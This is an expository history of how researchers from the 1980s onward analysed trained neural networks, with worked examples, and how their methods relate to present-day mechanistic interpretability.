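# Early Analyses of Trained Neural Networks and Their Relation to Modern Interpretability

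## Neural networks, their hidden units, and what counts as a precursor

An artificial neural network is a collection of simple numerical units joined by connections of varying strength. A training procedure adjusts the connections over many examples until the network's answers are good enough. The result is a long list of numbers that performs the task, though nobody specified the steps. Large language models are networks of this kind, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability now try to work out what happens inside them.

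Between the mid-1980s and the early 2010s, psychologists and neuroscientists trained small neural networks on tasks such as predicting the next word of a sentence, then examined what training had produced. They sorted the networks' internal states by similarity, plotted them, turned them into diagrams of states and transitions, recorded the activity of single units, and removed units. Many of these procedures look much like what researchers now do to language models. Determining whether the later researchers learned them from the earlier ones requires different evidence.

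Most of the early analysts belonged to connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intellectual abilities with neural networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, these networks are simplified models of the brain, in which units represent neurons and connection strengths represent the effects of synapses.

### Units, weights and backpropagation

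A single unit performs a simple calculation. It multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it (a number, often between 0 and 1) by the strength, or weight, of the connection, then adds up the products and its own constant, the bias. It then applies a nonlinear function to the total, commonly the S-shaped logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose three units with activations 1, 0 and 1 feed a fourth through weights of 2, −1 and −0.5, and the fourth has a bias of −0.5. Its total input is 2 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and its activation is about 0.73. If the second unit's activation were 1 instead of 0, the total would fall to 0 and the fourth unit's activation to 0.5. All the units in a network do roughly this sum, so what a trained network can do depends on its weights.

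A neural network's input units carry the data, its output units carry the answer, and its hidden units sit between them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) write in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that the states of the hidden units "are not specified by the task". Someone who trains a network to pronounce English decides which units stand for letters and which for sounds, but nobody decides what each hidden unit should stand for. Older networks called perceptrons also had intermediate detectors, but their designers fixed the connections into them by hand. A network with no hidden layer has nothing to analyse in this sense. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that such a network has no internal representation and must rely on the coding that the outside world provides.

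Backpropagation sets the weights, starting from small random values. It runs each training example forward through the network and measures the error as half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. It then works backward through the network to compute how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

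Suppose the unit above is an output unit and the right answer was 1, so its activation of 0.73 is 0.27 too low. By the chain rule, the error falls as the unit's total input rises, at a rate of 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.053. The rate for each weight is this rate times the activation of the sending unit, so it is about 0.053 for the weights from the two active units and zero for the weight from the inactive one. With a step size of 0.1, which Rumelhart and colleagues used for one of their networks, the first weight rises from 2 to about 2.005 and the middle weight does not change.

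Training examples don't specify the correct activation for a hidden unit, so the procedure uses the units it feeds to calculate how the error changes with its activation. For each of those units, the procedure multiplies the rate at which the error changes with that unit's total input by the connecting weight, then adds the results. Once it has the rates for one layer, it calculates those for the layer below in the same way. The whole cycle then repeats. One network in the 1986 paper needed 1,425 sweeps through its 64 training examples.

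The researchers chose the examples, the number of units and the step size, and training then adjusted each weight to reduce the error. Nobody assigned a meaning to any unit, so nobody knows what the hidden units do once training ends. The same is true of today's larger systems, of which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

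### Networks with memory

In the simplest networks, activation flows one way, from input to output, and the same input always gives the same output. This is awkward for language, where the right response to a word depends on the words before it. One remedy is to present the whole sequence at once, with a separate block of input units for each position. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, objected that this rigidly limits sequence length, and that a pattern and the same pattern shifted by two steps become quite different inputs, with nothing to show that they are related.

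Elman's alternative, the simple recurrent network, gives the hidden layer access to its own recent past. After each step the network copies the activations of the hidden units, one for one, to a set of context units. At the next step the hidden units receive the new input and the saved copy together. In symbols, with the biases left out:

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the list of hidden activations, U holds the weights from the input, W holds the weights from the context units, and f is the nonlinear function. Backpropagation adjusts U and W, while the copying connections stay fixed at 1.

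A network with one hidden unit can show this memory. In this example, U is 2, W is 3, the bias is −2, and the context unit starts at 0.5, as Elman's did. The hidden activation is about 0.61 after the inputs 1, 0 and about 0.30 after 0, 0. The current input is 0 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the previous input.

What such a network keeps in memory depends on the task, sometimes in unexpected ways. In one of Elman's simulations, a network with two hidden units read a stream of bits and had to predict the next one. Every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it (1 if they differed, 0 if they matched). After 600 passes through a 3,000-bit stream, the network's error dropped at every third bit, where prediction was possible. One hidden unit had become highly active when the input repeated itself, and the other when the input alternated. Elman noted that networks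 that receive both bits at once find a different solution. So even for a function of two bits, a researcher can't predict what the hidden units will do from the task alone.

### State space and distributed representation

The two hidden activations in that network can be plotted as coordinates on a plane. Each moment of processing is then a point, and a sequence of inputs traces a path from point to point. The space of possible hidden activations is called the network's state space, and it has one dimension for each hidden unit. The network that Elman trained on simple sentences had 150 hidden units, so its state space has 150 dimensions and can't be drawn. Van Gelder (1991), in *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation*, compares state space with the physicist's description of a pendulum, where displacement and velocity together fix the state and the swing is a trajectory through the possible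 states.

Van Gelder also saw that such a description leaves out the system's parts and how they interact. One can explain a car engine by its parts and their interactions, or by how quantities such as temperature and revolutions per minute change together. Unlike the carburettor, these quantities are not parts that a mechanic can remove. Similarly, an account of a network in terms of paths through state space may accurately describe where the activity goes without identifying the connections that send it there. Several of the early analyses are of this kind, which matters when comparing them with later work that tries to identify the parts.

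State space is useful largely because single units are often hard to interpret. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguished local representations, in which each thing has its own unit, from distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. In their example, the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, so training a network on the fact that chimpanzees like onions changes weights that the gorilla pattern also uses, and the network partly extends the fact to gorillas. With a local code, a designer would have to add another mechanism to get that generalisation.

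Distributed representations make a network harder to understand. Elman wrote that the activation of an individual unit "may be uninterpretable in isolation", since only the whole pattern carries the meaning. Hinton and colleagues went further, warning that even a person who has set every connection by hand can have an illusory sense of understanding when the network's behavior depends on the interacting pattern. Researchers studying a trained network could therefore either hope that some units would be readable anyway or find methods for analyzing whole patterns at once.

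### Why the early analysts looked inside

McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, who made connectionism famous, wrote in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* that their models' resemblance to the brain was part of the attraction, but not the main part. "We are, after all, cognitive scientists," they wrote, and the models appealed to them for psychological and computational reasons. Computational neuroscientists compared the units of trained networks with neurons that they or others had recorded in animals. Both groups used networks as models of something else, the mind or the brain. They had no need to audit the networks for danger, since an Elman network, for example, only predicted the next word in sentences of two or three words.

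Good performance was not enough, though, to support claims about minds. The dominant view in cognitive science held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols under rules, as in a digital computer. Some connectionists wanted to replace that view, while others thought the brain's networks might simply carry out the symbolic program at a lower level. A network that handles grammar correctly is compatible with either position, so choosing between them requires examining its internal workings to find out how it handles grammar.

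Backpropagation gave researchers a further reason to analyze hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that the procedure, in its current form, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". They offered psychology a demonstration that gradual error correction can produce interesting internal representations, and that demonstration is only as good as the description of the representations. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, went further, arguing that a connectionist network is neither a theory of cognition nor a simulation of one, though it may help in developing a theory. The objection has force because a network can match human data due to its designer's hypothesis, the learning procedure, or an incidental choice such as using forty hidden units instead of twenty. The match explains little unless researchers can tell which of these produced it.

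### The present-day vocabulary

Mechanistic interpretability, a name that spread after 2020, studies the network itself rather than treating it as a stand-in for a mind. People want to understand the network because they use it and may have reason to fear it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define the field as reverse engineering the computations and representations that a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can follow, ideally as explicit as pseudocode. They say it differs from other interpretability research chiefly in its ambition for completeness and its strong motivation towards AI safety.

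Two terms, "feature" and "circuit", recur. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a basic unit of a network's representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors, though they concede that the notion is "central yet elusive". A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues trace the research programme behind the term "circuit" to work from 2020. That work treated networks as compositions of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms, which in van Gelder's terms is explanation by parts.

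Single units are still hard to interpret. Researchers now call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. A leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks store more features than they have units by letting the features overlap. This is partly the older idea of distributed representation under a new name. But Elman allowed that a unit might not refer to any feature at all, while under the current hypothesis there are definite features that can be recovered by finding the right directions in state space.

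### Resemblance, influence and rediscovery

Calling Elman or Hinton a precursor of modern interpretability could mean at least three things, some of which are harder to establish than others.

Resemblance of method is the weakest ground for calling early work a precursor. It can be shown by comparing what two groups of researchers did, without historical evidence that one influenced the other. It also comes in degrees, because the same calculation can support claims of very different strength. If a researcher groups hidden states by similarity and finds nouns in one cluster and verbs in another, this shows that the states differ between nouns and verbs, but not that the network uses the difference to produce its output. A drop in performance after a unit is removed is evidence that the network uses the unit, but leaves open what the unit represents. An early analysis deserves credit for what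 it could show by these standards, whether or not anyone later read it.

Documented influence requires evidence of a connection, such as a citation, an acknowledgement, a teacher or borrowed code. Michael Jordan's influence on Elman is explicit. In his paper, Elman describes a 1986 network by Jordan that fed its own outputs back as input, writes that "this approach can be modified", and then feeds back the hidden units instead.

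A claim of independent rediscovery also needs evidence. In the case of backpropagation, Rumelhart and colleagues report in their paper that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had each found variants of the procedure independently. Without such a statement, rediscovery is hard to prove. If a later paper doesn't cite an earlier one, its authors may never have heard of it, or they may have learned the method from a colleague or a textbook that no longer mentioned its origin. Both papers may also have drawn on a common source. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, goes back to work by statisticians in 1901 and 1933, and a connectionist and a present-day engineer could each have learned it in a statistics course.

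Careful authors mark these differences in their choice of verb. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions, "are built directly on" decades of earlier work on sparse coding. They say only that recent circuit discovery in language models "resonate[s] with" the extraction of finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s. They also list Hinton's and Elman's studies among work that "can also be considered part of" the field's history "from today's perspective". This judgement is retrospective and doesn't show how closely, if at all, the field's founders had read Elman.

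## Reading the weights of small networks

The most direct way to learn how a trained network works is to write down all its weights and follow the arithmetic. Rumelhart and colleagues did this in their backpropagation paper for a network that detects symmetry. It has six input units, each set to 0 or 1, two hidden units, and one output unit that should turn on only when the six digits read the same in both directions. The network needs the hidden units because direct connections from input to output could only add up the evidence from individual digits, and a single digit gives no evidence about whether the whole string is symmetric.

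### The symmetry detector

Training produced these weights from the six inputs to the two hidden units (A and B):

| Input unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Weight to B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Inputs that mirror each other, such as the first and the sixth, have weights of equal size and opposite sign. B's weights are A's with the signs reversed, to within 0.1.

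For the symmetric string 110011, unit A receives 14.2 − 3.6 + 3.6 − 14.2 = 0 from the inputs, and B also receives 0. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off. Since neither suppresses the output unit, its positive bias of 6.4 turns it on. The same cancellation happens for all eight symmetric strings of six digits.

The string 110100 has the same left half. Unit A receives 14.2 − 3.6 − 7.2 = 3.4, and B receives −14.2 + 3.6 + 7.1 = −3.5. A comes on, and its weight of −8.8 to the output unit outweighs the bias of 6.4, so the output goes off. Reversing the string to 001011 flips the sign of both sums, so B comes on instead. The network needs two hidden units because each detects the asymmetric strings that the other misses.

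The sizes of the weights, which are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, also matter. If the weights kept their signs but were all equal in size, the asymmetric string 100100 would also add up to zero, and the network would wrongly classify it as symmetric. With the trained weights, the eight possible left halves send A eight different amounts: −3.6, 0, 3.6, 7.2, 10.6, 14.2, 17.8 and 21.4. Only the mirror-image right half cancels each amount exactly, and any other right half leaves a difference of at least about 3.4. This explains the network's answer for every possible input.

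### Parity, codes and a failed addition

In a longer chapter, *Learning Internal Representations* (1986), the same three researchers describe another run on the symmetry problem, which ended with the same arrangement of weights after 1,208 presentations of each string. They had not expected two hidden units to be enough, and found the solution much more elegant than any they had considered. They often gave a network more hidden units than it needed, found on reading it that some went unused, and worked out a smaller solution from the rest.

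They read several other networks in the same way. In the parity problem, the output should be 1 when the input contains an odd number of 1s, which is difficult because changing any single digit changes the answer. One trained network with four inputs and four hidden units solved it by turning on as many hidden units as there were 0s in the input, wherever those 0s were. The connections from the hidden units to the output alternated between positive and negative, so their effects cancelled when an even number of hidden units were on and left a remainder when an odd number were. The researchers' diagram of this solution simplifies what training produces by using weights of exactly 1 and −1.

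Another network had to pass eight different inputs through only three hidden units and reproduce them at its output. Three units that are each on or off have exactly eight combinations, so the researchers expected a binary code. In the run they report, some of the hidden activations settled at 0.5 instead. Anyone who assumed that each unit was on or off would have misread this code, because rounding 0.5 down gives the first and eighth inputs the same pattern, and rounding it up gives the sixth and seventh the same pattern.

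The most practical case is a network that failed. It had to add two numbers between 0 and 3 in binary, using two hidden units, the first of which could send its activation to the second but not receive any back. In about half of the runs, it got every sum right except 3 + 3, for which it gave 4. The connections showed that this happened because the second unit had learned to detect a carry from the lowest digits. The first unit needed that carry to work out the next digit but had no connection through which to receive it.

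### Hinton's family trees

These tasks all have known solutions that a programmer could write down. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, chose a task where the main interest was which concepts the network would form. He invented two families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and family trees of identical shape. Twelve relationships, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, connect the people and yield 104 facts. Each fact is a triple of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network receives the first two and must supply the third. When there are several right answers, as with Colin, who has two aunts, it should turn on the output unit for each.

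Hinton deliberately gave each person a separate input unit, so the input contains no cue that Colin is more like his sister than like an Italian grandfather. The 24 person units feed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units feed another six. Both groups of six feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds six more hidden units, and these feed 24 output units, one per person. Having only six units to represent 24 people favors similar patterns for people who play similar roles.

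Hinton plotted the weights that each of those six units receives from the 24 people to see what the units had come to represent. Each weight appears as a small rectangle, white if it is positive and black if it is negative, with an area proportional to its size. Researchers now call such a plot a Hinton diagram, though it has no name in either of the 1986 papers. Patterns of colour and size are quicker to spot in it than in a table of numbers. Hinton also arranged the people in an order that makes the weights much easier to read than a random order would. He put the 12 English people in one row and each person's Italian counterpart directly below. A unit that distinguishes the nationalities then has rows of contrasting colours, while a unit that ignores nationality has two rows that look alike.

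Unit 1 mainly coded nationality, which most of the other units did not represent. Unit 2 coded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one. Unit 6 coded the branch of the family. None of these features is explicit in the inputs or the training facts.

Hinton was initially surprised that none of the six units representing the first person coded that person's sex. He traced this to his choice of relationships. Words such as "aunt" and "nephew" already fix the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex is redundant, and one of the six relationship units coded only the sex of the second person. He argued that including a word such as "spouse" would have made the first person's sex more useful for the network to code. Retraining the network could test this prediction, but Hinton doesn't report doing so.

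He had also changed the training to make the weights easier to read, shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each update so that a weight stayed large only if it kept helping to reduce the error. He ran this version for 1,500 sweeps, although 573 without the shrinkage were enough to bring the error close to zero. As a side effect, the diagram might show two units where one would do. Two units sometimes developed nearly the same weights at half the size, because two half-sized weights incur less shrinkage than one full-sized weight.

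Tests on facts left out of training give some evidence that the network used these codes. Hinton held back four of the 104 facts, trained on the other 100, and repeated the procedure from new random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three. The backpropagation paper mentions only the network that got all four right. Four test cases are very few, but simple associations between input and output would have pointed to the wrong answers, since the first person in each test had never appeared with the correct second person in training. In every test case plotted, the network also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family, as one would expect if the two families share most of their code. Comparing this network with one trained on a single tree would better test whether one tree helps with the other, but Hinton reports no such comparison.

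### The claim to be first

In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write that the backpropagation paper "arguably represents the first mechanistic interpretability study". Their reasons are that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams inspected each activation and weight, compared the learned algorithm with human intuition, and labelled the rules that each neuron and weight encodes.

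For the symmetry detector, this is a fair description. The network has 14 weights and three biases, and the paper accounts for all of them. A present-day study would probably remove a unit to see what happens. The researchers didn't, but the result is easy to calculate from their account. Without unit B, for example, the network would classify 001011 as symmetric.

For the family-tree network, the backpropagation paper shows only the 144 weights from the people to the first six hidden units. If each layer connects fully to the next, the network has 576 weights, so the paper shows a quarter of them. It labels three of the six units. Hinton's own paper adds the 72 weights from the relationships, but neither paper explains what the individual units of the central layer do. Hinton gives a hypothetical example of a unit that comes on when the first person is old and the relationship requires two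 people of the same age, and then signals that the answer is old too, but he doesn't identify such a unit in the trained network.

"First" is also doubtful, because the survey by Mueller and colleagues itself lists a 1985 paper by McClelland and Rumelhart among studies of networks small enough to interpret by hand. Human intuition was also not quite the standard of comparison they suggest, since the network's solution to the symmetry problem was better than the one the researchers had in mind. More narrowly, the backpropagation paper does contain an early, impressive and unusually complete reverse engineering of one very small network.

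### Why full inspection was possible

The weights could be read partly because the networks were small. Seventeen numbers fit in a small diagram, and one person can check them all in an afternoon. The known meanings of the inputs mattered at least as much, because a weight is only informative if the reader knows what the sending unit stands for. Hinton could read the weights into unit 2 because each came from a named person. Even though his network had fewer than a hundred hidden and output units combined, the weights into the central layer, one layer up, are harder to read because that layer receives patterns spread over 12 hidden units, some of them without labels.

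Researchers soon looked for ways around this. Some pruned the least important units before examining the rest, and others used contribution analysis, which multiplies each weight by the activation it carries. Both methods still required someone to interpret the results.

Researchers returned to reading weights in the 2020 "Circuits" work on image-recognition networks, after several years of making pictures of what hidden units respond to. Once two units have plausible labels, researchers can read the weight between them much as Hinton read the weights from his named people. Later work in this tradition usually starts from one behaviour and isolates the part of the network responsible for it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that the same weight can contribute differently to many behaviours. An account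 of its role in one of them is therefore incomplete, whereas the account of the symmetry detector covers everything that network does.

### Splitting weights into simpler parts

Many units in a language model are polysemantic, so a single weight may have no clear meaning either. Parameter decomposition looks for better parts to read. It rewrites each table, or matrix, of weights W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

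W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each V is a pattern of incoming activity that one piece responds to, and the matching U is the pattern that the piece sends on. In the symmetry detector, almost the whole first layer is a single piece, because B's weights are nearly A's with the signs reversed. Its V is the row of weights into A, which measures how far the string departs from symmetry, and its U is (1, −1), which sends that measurement to A and its negative to B. On a symmetric string the piece contributes nothing, so removing it would not change the answer.

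Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to split a language model's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. For any given input, as few pieces as possible should matter, and removing any combination of the others should barely change the output. There are too many combinations to check them all, so an earlier version of the method, from 2025, tested random ones. The 2026 version searches for the removals that change the output most, which is a harder test to pass.

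The methods of 2025 worked on toy networks, and researchers had applied one of them to a single layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), which adapts the approach to a chosen set of inputs to save computation, gives the model's size as 28 million parameters without the embeddings, the tables that convert words to vectors and back. The subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found were about as easy to interpret as the parts found by rival methods. Attention layers move information between words and are divided into components called heads. Several subcomponents in these layers did one recognizable job across several heads. The researchers also traced how subcomponents interact when the model chooses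 a gendered pronoun or closes a bracket, and they edited the weights by hand to change the model's predictions about emotions in a predictable way. The edit is good evidence for their account of the weights, because a wrong account would be unlikely to predict its effect.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) raises a serious objection to this approach: a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which pieces the model uses. For example, the symmetry detector's layer could be treated as one piece or split into three that add up to the same weights, each comparing one digit with its mirror image. The rule that as few pieces as possible should matter favours the single piece, but a person might reasonably find the three comparisons a better explanation. *Weights Read and Write Features* proposes decomposing activations and weights together,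 so that each piece of the weights connects features that occur when the model runs. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that calling their components the true mechanisms requires accepting that true mechanisms exist in networks larger than toys.

### Training networks to be readable

Hinton's shrinking weights anticipated a different strategy, changing the training to make the raw weights easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took this much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code, and after each training step set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections to follow.

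They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it when everything else was frozen at its average activation. One circuit for the quotation mark task has 12 nodes and nine connections. Near the start of the model, one unit detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Across the tasks, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Deleting a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on them.

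Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Reading the connections of the 1986 addition network had also explained a specific mistake, but one that researchers had already seen.

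Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the leading systems. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains difficult. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they doubted that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance.

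Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied how many weights in such a model can be understood without choosing a task. They had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters, then tested the rule on new text by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this should preserve most of the weight's benefit, and keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply should preserve little. They didn't count rules that applied to more than half of the text. This is a more modest goal than that of the 1986 analysis, because the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation.

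On their strictest test, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model passed, as did 9.6% of those from another sparse model. Among weights whose removal had a large effect, roughly a quarter passed. The pass rate was 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture as the second sparse model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small language model trained in the usual way.

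## Clustering hidden activations and comparing their geometry

When a network's weights are too hard to interpret, an analyst can instead check which inputs produce similar hidden activations. If "boy" and "girl" produce nearly the same pattern and "eat" produces a very different one, the analyst can describe how the hidden layer separates the words without interpreting any single unit. Connectionists often made these comparisons with hierarchical clustering, which turns the distances between patterns into a tree.

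### From distances to a tree

Suppose a network with two hidden units produces these activations for four words:

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| dog | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| chase | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| sleep | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The distance between two words is the straight-line distance between their points in state space. "Cat" and "dog" are 0.10 apart, and "chase" and "sleep" are 0.20 apart. The other four distances are larger. "Cat" is 0.86 from "chase" and 0.99 from "sleep", and "dog" is 0.78 from "chase" and 0.92 from "sleep".

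Clustering starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. "Cat" and "dog" are the closest, so they merge first. Complete linkage, a common rule for measuring the distance between two groups, takes the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. By this rule, the new pair is 0.86 from "chase" and 0.99 from "sleep". "Chase" and "sleep" are much closer to each other, so they merge next, and the two pairs then merge at a distance of 0.99. When the merges are drawn as a tree, the height of each join shows the distance between the groups it connects, so this tree has two low joins under a very high one.

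The analyst adds the labels "noun" and "verb" after looking at the result; the clustering procedure doesn't use them. The procedure also builds a tree from any set of vectors, including random ones, so branches alone don't prove that the activations have meaningful structure.

### NETtalk

Clustering suited NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, because its 18,629 weights, including each unit's threshold, were too many to read one by one. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) moved text through a seven-letter window one letter at a time, and the network had to give the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, for the middle letter. The window had 29 input units for each position, or 203 in all. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units.

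The network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed got 95% of phonemes right on the 1,000 common words it was trained on. A network without hidden units levelled off at 82%, so the hidden layer improved accuracy. About 20% of the hidden units were highly active for a typical input. A few units were easy to label, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities.

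To study patterns across all the hidden units, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activations for each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". They then clustered the resulting 79 vectors, each with 80 numbers, by complete linkage. The resulting tree separated vowels from consonants completely. The vowel patterns grouped next by letter, while the consonant patterns grouped more by similarity of sound.

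The split between vowels and consonants is not very surprising, given how the researchers coded the phonemes. They described each one by how a speaker produces it, and every vowel had a height feature that ordinary consonants lacked, so the hidden layer had to support quite different outputs for the two groups. The difference in how the two groups are arranged internally is more informative, because the coding doesn't so obviously require it.

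Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and they couldn't find units in different networks that had the same function. But the trees had the same main branches. They concluded that a network's stable properties belong to groups of units, and that the detailed connections between neurons in the cortex might also reveal little about function. But the symmetry detector ended with the same arrangement of weights in both reported runs, so their conclusion may apply mainly to networks with many equally good solutions.

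### Word classes from word order

Elman used clustering to test whether his simple recurrent network could learn word classes from word order alone. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a 29-word vocabulary. Its templates specified which classes of noun and verb could go together. For example, humans could eat food, while monsters could also eat humans.

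Each word had its own input unit, and two units were spare, so each word's vector had a single 1 and thirty 0s. Any two of these vectors are orthogonal and equally far apart, so the input did not encode that "cat" is more like "dog" than like "smash". Elman joined the sentences without breaks into a stream of about 27,500 words (his paper gives three slightly different totals). He then trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict each next word over six passes through the stream.

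The raw error was 0.88, not far below the 1.0 that a network could score by turning every output off. Some error was unavoidable because several words could follow any given beginning. Elman therefore counted how often each word came next after each beginning in the training sentences, and compared the network's outputs with those frequencies. Measured this way, the error was 0.053. The average cosine between the outputs and the frequencies was 0.916, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

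Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through once more and saved the hidden activations at every word. He averaged the activations for each word and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree split first into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided by whether they required, allowed or never took a direct object. Among the nouns, animates separated from inanimates, humans from animals, and large animals from small ones. The inanimates included separate groups for breakable things and foods.

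The network recovered these classes from word order, without any information about what the words refer to. Elman quotes McClelland's joke that this is like trying to learn a language by listening to the radio. The classes came from Elman's sentence generator, so the network didn't discover anything about English that he hadn't put there.

### Plate's warning

In a footnote, Elman relayed a warning from Tony Plate that the averaging could produce such a tree even in a network that had learned nothing. A hidden pattern depends on the preceding words as well as the current one, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words. The average pattern for "boy" across all its contexts will therefore be similar to the average for "girl".

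For example, suppose a hidden unit in an untrained network receives 0.5 from the context units after a noun and 0.1 after a verb. In Elman's sentences a verb always follows a noun, so every verb's average includes 0.5 from the context. Nouns follow both nouns and verbs, so their averages include a value between 0.1 and 0.5. Each word also contributes through its random input weights, but these contributions are no more alike within a class than between classes. Across 150 units, the shared contexts can make the verbs' averages more like each other and less like the nouns'.

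As a check, Elman recommended clustering the individual occurrences without averaging them. Each occurrence of a word should lie closer to other occurrences of that word than to those of any other word. He clustered every occurrence in the stream, which produced a tree too large to print. He reports that it matched the earlier tree, with each word's branch dividing further into its occurrences, and that no occurrence fell into another word's branch. Within the branches for "boy" and "girl", most occurrences at the start of a sentence grouped together, as did those at the end.

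This answers only part of the objection, by showing that the averages were not blends of widely scattered patterns. An untrained network could pass the same check if its input weights were strong enough to outweigh the context, and its words could still group into nouns and verbs higher up the tree for the reason Plate gave. Clustering the same network's patterns before training would have been a more direct test, but Elman doesn't report doing so. The accuracy of the network's predictions is better evidence. The output units receive only the hidden activations, so those activations must have carried usable information about which words could come next.

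The same objection applies to NETtalk's tree. Its 79 vectors were also averages over contexts, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared their trained networks only with one another.

Another of Elman's tests illustrates Plate's point. He invented a word, "zog", gave it an input pattern the network had never received, and put it in place of "man" in 10,000 new sentences. With the weights still frozen, "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had occupied. Elman compared this to a person guessing the meaning of a new word from its surroundings. But if "zog" used one of the spare input units, as it probably did, training had never adjusted the weights from that unit, so the word's place in the tree must have come from the contexts, as processed by the trained part of the network. The result shows that the network's memory carried information about what kind of word was due, and that context can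 place a word correctly when the network has learned nothing about the word itself.

### Random networks as a test

Researchers now often repeat an analysis on a network with random weights, the comparison missing from Elman's paper. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then on the activations of versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, the embeddings were random too.

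To score the features that an autoencoder finds, a language model reads passages that activate a feature, writes a short description of it, and then uses the description to judge which marked words in other passages activate the feature. In many settings, features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word fresh random numbers in place of its usual embedding, the scores fell to near chance, so good scores required each word to have a consistent embedding.

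In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of words than in random models, where they remained tied to one or a few. The scores didn't capture this difference. A feature that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to describe, but it may reflect just the input. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a sparse structure that random layers preserve or even strengthen, and they leave open which effect matters more. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

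As in Plate's warning, structure in the data survives random processing and looks like something the network learned. The result also depends on the method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in the individual dimensions of three language models, without an autoencoder. With random weights, two of the models yielded none of the 175 features tested and the third yielded 11. An open-ended search found one feature across all three random models, and it responded to an incoherent set including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". These comparisons with random models are much stronger evidence for the method than a high score on trained models alone would be.

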